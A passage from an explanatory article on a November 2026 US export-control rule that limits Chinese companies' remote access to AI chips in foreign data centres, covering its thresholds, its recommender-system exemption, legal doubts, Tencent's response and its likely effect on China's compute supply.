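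|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| All AI computing power available to China | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Share from remote access | 22% | 32% |

By this forecast, rented capacity would have provided 43% of the growth in China's computing power in 2027. The rule therefore threatened China's expansion plans more than the 2026 share suggests.

Nobody can count these chips directly. Smuggled chips, which the institute puts at a further fifth of the supply, leave few records, and data centres seldom name their tenants. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two ways to estimate the supply. One adds up the chips that Chinese companies could have obtained from each source, and the other works back from the computing power their models would need.

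The results depend heavily on the method. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, put remote access at more than a third of China's computing power. In November it used a new model and put the share at about a fifth, although rented capacity had grown since April. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented chips at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, which implies a total of some 6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity is close to the institute's, and the shares differ mainly because ChinaTalk counts more computing power inside China.

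ChinaTalk estimates that the rented share rises to a third among clusters big enough to train large models, because domestic chips tend to be in smaller clusters.

### Who needs a licence?

BIS released the rule on Monday 16 November, as Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reported the next day. WilmerHale gives the release date as 15 November, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives it as 19 November, but the deadlines run from the date the rule took effect. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), that was 19 November, when the rule was scheduled to be published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS takes public comments until 19 January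 2027.

The main provision requires anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to get a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the chips. The rule treats a foreign subsidiary of Tencent as Chinese because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule applies in the same way to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

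The data centre's operator may have to apply for the licence, but Tencent does not, since it is only the tenant. If an operator that imported its chips lawfully later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the new use as a transfer of the chips and requires a licence for it (National Law Review, 2026).

Exporters must also obtain a data centre's records of its checks on its own customers, including whether Chinese owners control any tenant, directly or indirectly. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, so an arrangement like the one with NowNaw would not avoid it. If a company from another country trained a model for Tencent on rented chips above the limit, its supplier would also need a licence.

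BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", which share work over a network as if they were one, so operators cannot stay below the limit by splitting a large cluster between buildings. Unconnected data centres can each provide up to 12 million TPP. That capacity is of little use for training a large model but might help Tencent serve users abroad.

Operators that already rented more than the limit to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. BIS guidance on 1 December gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. BIS will judge applications case by case. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not say which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence. ChinaTalk thinks the penalty would be restrictions on future chip exports to the operator, which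 would still be serious for a company that needs new chips every few years.

A separate provision requires a licence for sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers these countries likely transit points for smuggled chips. Recipients whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. Oracle could send chips to its own data centres in these countries without this licence, but it would need one under the main provision if it rented more than the limit to Tencent. Japan and Australia are not on the list, so only the main provision affects Datasection's data centres there.

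The rule also made it harder for fabs outside China to produce AI chips for Chinese designers. BIS narrowed an option that had let some fabs and packaging companies certify that a chip was too weak to need a licence. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. This matters for Tencent because its management said in May that some of the new supply of Chinese-designed chips came from fabs in neighbouring countries. Tom's Hardware reports that about 1 million of the up to 3.5 million domestic chips expected in 2026 came from factories overseas. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually but is unsure about data-centre chips.

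### The limit in chips

An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At the exact figure of 15,832, the limit of 12 million TPP allows up to 757 H100s. National Law Review gives the figures for other chips.

| Chip | TPP | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
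| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

According to WilmerHale, the limit applies to the combined use of all the Chinese companies at a data centre. If a Malaysian operator had 2,000 H100s and rented 400 each to Tencent and Alibaba, it would be over the limit, although neither company's 400 would exceed it alone. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year, more than twice as much.

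Datasection's first 5,000 B200s have a combined TPP of 180 million, which is 15 times the limit. If the chips in the Oracle lease were as powerful as H100s, their combined TPP would have been at least 130 times the limit.

A rough calculation shows how the limit affects training. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters, like Hy4, on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, at six per active parameter per token. If the chips average 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take about 11 months, and the 5,000 B200s near Osaka would take a little over three weeks. Tencent could use a cluster below the limit for experiments or to train a small model, but it could hardly keep up with competitors that release a large model every few months.

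### The exemption for recommender systems

The main provision does not apply to computing that a data centre provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app, rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The definition excludes anything that generates new content.

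Tencent's advertising depends on this kind of system. Models that predict which advertisement a Weixin user will respond to, or that choose short videos, seem to fit the definition. Tencent could in principle train them on any number of rented B300s. But it could not use the same chips for Hy4 at quieter times, because the exemption covers only chips used solely for such a system. It would also have to send data abroad about its users' behaviour. The exemption is therefore more likely to protect capacity that Tencent already uses for this work than to add much more.

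ByteDance may gain more. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. Chris McGuire, an analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, warned that a broad reading of the exemption would create a huge loophole. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a rack of GPUs whether it is ranking videos or training a language model, so BIS would depend on the operator's records.

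### Legal doubts and enforcement

BIS may not have had the power to make every part of the rule. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit authority over cloud access, but Congress did not pass the bill. WilmerHale sees this history and the bureau's earlier advice on cloud services as reasons to doubt its authority. An operator could cite both in court to argue that BIS can control chips but not what their owners do with them over a network.

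BIS took the opposite position. It said that its 2023 rule had always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing, and it invited companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. On this reading, the suppliers of a data centre that served only Tencent would have needed a licence all along. Datasection had said that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia approved its use of the chips.

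The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, since a chip installed there has not left the country. Tencent could apparently still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies were already looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties. People in the industry told the newspaper that such deals were risky and that large enough clusters would be hard to find.

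The rule nevertheless had an effect within days. Bankers began to reconsider loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use. By the end of November, parts of Asia had spare computing capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Operators were evidently taking the rule seriously before BIS had enforced it. Datasection's confidence that it could replace Tencent within a week looks less justified.

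### Tencent's response

On the 18 November results call, Lau told analysts that the restrictions would slow the training of Tencent's Hy models and delay updates, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. This is more credible than most of what companies tell investors about regulation, because Lau had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage. Mitchell's claim on the same call that cloud revenue was safe concerned inference, so it does not contradict Lau's statement about training.

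Lau did not say how long the delay would be. Tencent released the preview of Hy3 in April and Hy4 in November. At a similar pace, the next model would arrive around the middle of 2027, and no delay will be visible before then.

Reports about two smaller developers suggest how long the delays could be. Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign capacity. If computing power is the only limit, losing half of it doubles the length of a training run, while losing a fifth adds only 25%. The Moonshot estimate therefore implies that more than half of its training capacity was abroad. Tencent's share is unknown.

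Tencent is in a better position than these two. It is believed to hold one of the large stocks of Nvidia chips in China, it is near the front of the queue for the best domestic chips, and its other businesses can pay for a slower programme. It also has unused US approval for the other 65,000 H200s. If the Chinese government let them in, they would have nearly six times the computing power of the first 5,000 B200s near Osaka. Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China by November, so the chips would have to come from the stock in Hong Kong.

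Tencent's management also predicted that more Chinese companies would turn to domestic chips and that this would help a domestic supply chain grow faster. In the short term, the shift could hurt Tencent as a buyer. Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand even before the rule, so companies that lose their rented Nvidia chips will compete with Tencent for the same Huawei chips.

### Do the controls slow Chinese AI or help its chip industry?

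Supporters of the controls say they keep Chinese developers from catching up with American ones by limiting their access to computing power. Critics say the controls give Chinese chipmakers a captive market and push China to replace American technology. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, who expects both slower innovation at Chinese AI companies and "great news" for Chinese chipmakers.

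The best evidence for the slowdown is the amount of computing power China could lose. Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026. Measured by peak 16-bit speed, these equal roughly 800,000 to 900,000 H100s. Estimates of rented capacity range from 1 million to 1.2 million H100s. If China lost all of it, Huawei would need more than a year's output at the 2026 rate to replace it.

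ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay China in reaching a given level of computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every 10 percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month. The six-month delay in the article's title would require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of rented capacity. With weak enforcement, the delay could be only a month or two. The gap between models is probably smaller than the delay in computing power, because developers who are behind can copy what works for others.

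Distillation is a way of copying a stronger model by training another model on its outputs. American companies tightened their defences against it in the same months, which makes the effect of the controls harder to isolate. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Voice of America that these defences would affect Chinese developers sooner than the loss of rented chips. He said distillation helps with the later stages of training and smaller updates, while losing the chips would mostly hurt the long initial training runs for new flagship models. A late release in November 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the rule itself was working.

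The best evidence on the other side is that Chinese companies moved toward domestic chips once Nvidia chips became hard to get. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people cited in the Hindustan Times article. It had failed to train an earlier model on them. A successful V5 would be the first good evidence that domestic chips can train a leading model, and Tencent and others could learn from the software. Alibaba plans to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

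Chinese policy also contributed to this shift. China's government had been blocking the H200, which the United States was willing to sell, and Guangdong officials were pressing Tencent to buy Chinese chips before the rule came out. Chinese chipmakers would have had a protected home market even without the rule. The rule added pressure on the training work that Chinese companies had moved abroad, where China's import restrictions did not apply.

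Chipmakers also cannot immediately produce more chips to meet the extra demand. The supply of high-bandwidth memory was already limiting output. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its HBM3 is usable. Extra demand will therefore probably raise prices first. Higher prices can pay for new factories, and engineers can adapt training software, but both take time. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that 2027 would be critical in showing whether domestic systems could sustain long training runs.

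Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but the move to domestic chips makes China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. The slowdown comes first because an operator can cut off a tenant in a day, while a new memory plant takes years to build.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, projects that under very optimistic assumptions Huawei's production will double from 2 million chips in 2026 to 4 million in 2027, but its computing power will fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's because Nvidia's output will grow faster. The two sides also measure success differently, so critics of the controls can cite Huawei's rising production while supporters cite its decline relative to Nvidia. China could eventually make all the AI chips it uses and still have far less computing power than the United States.
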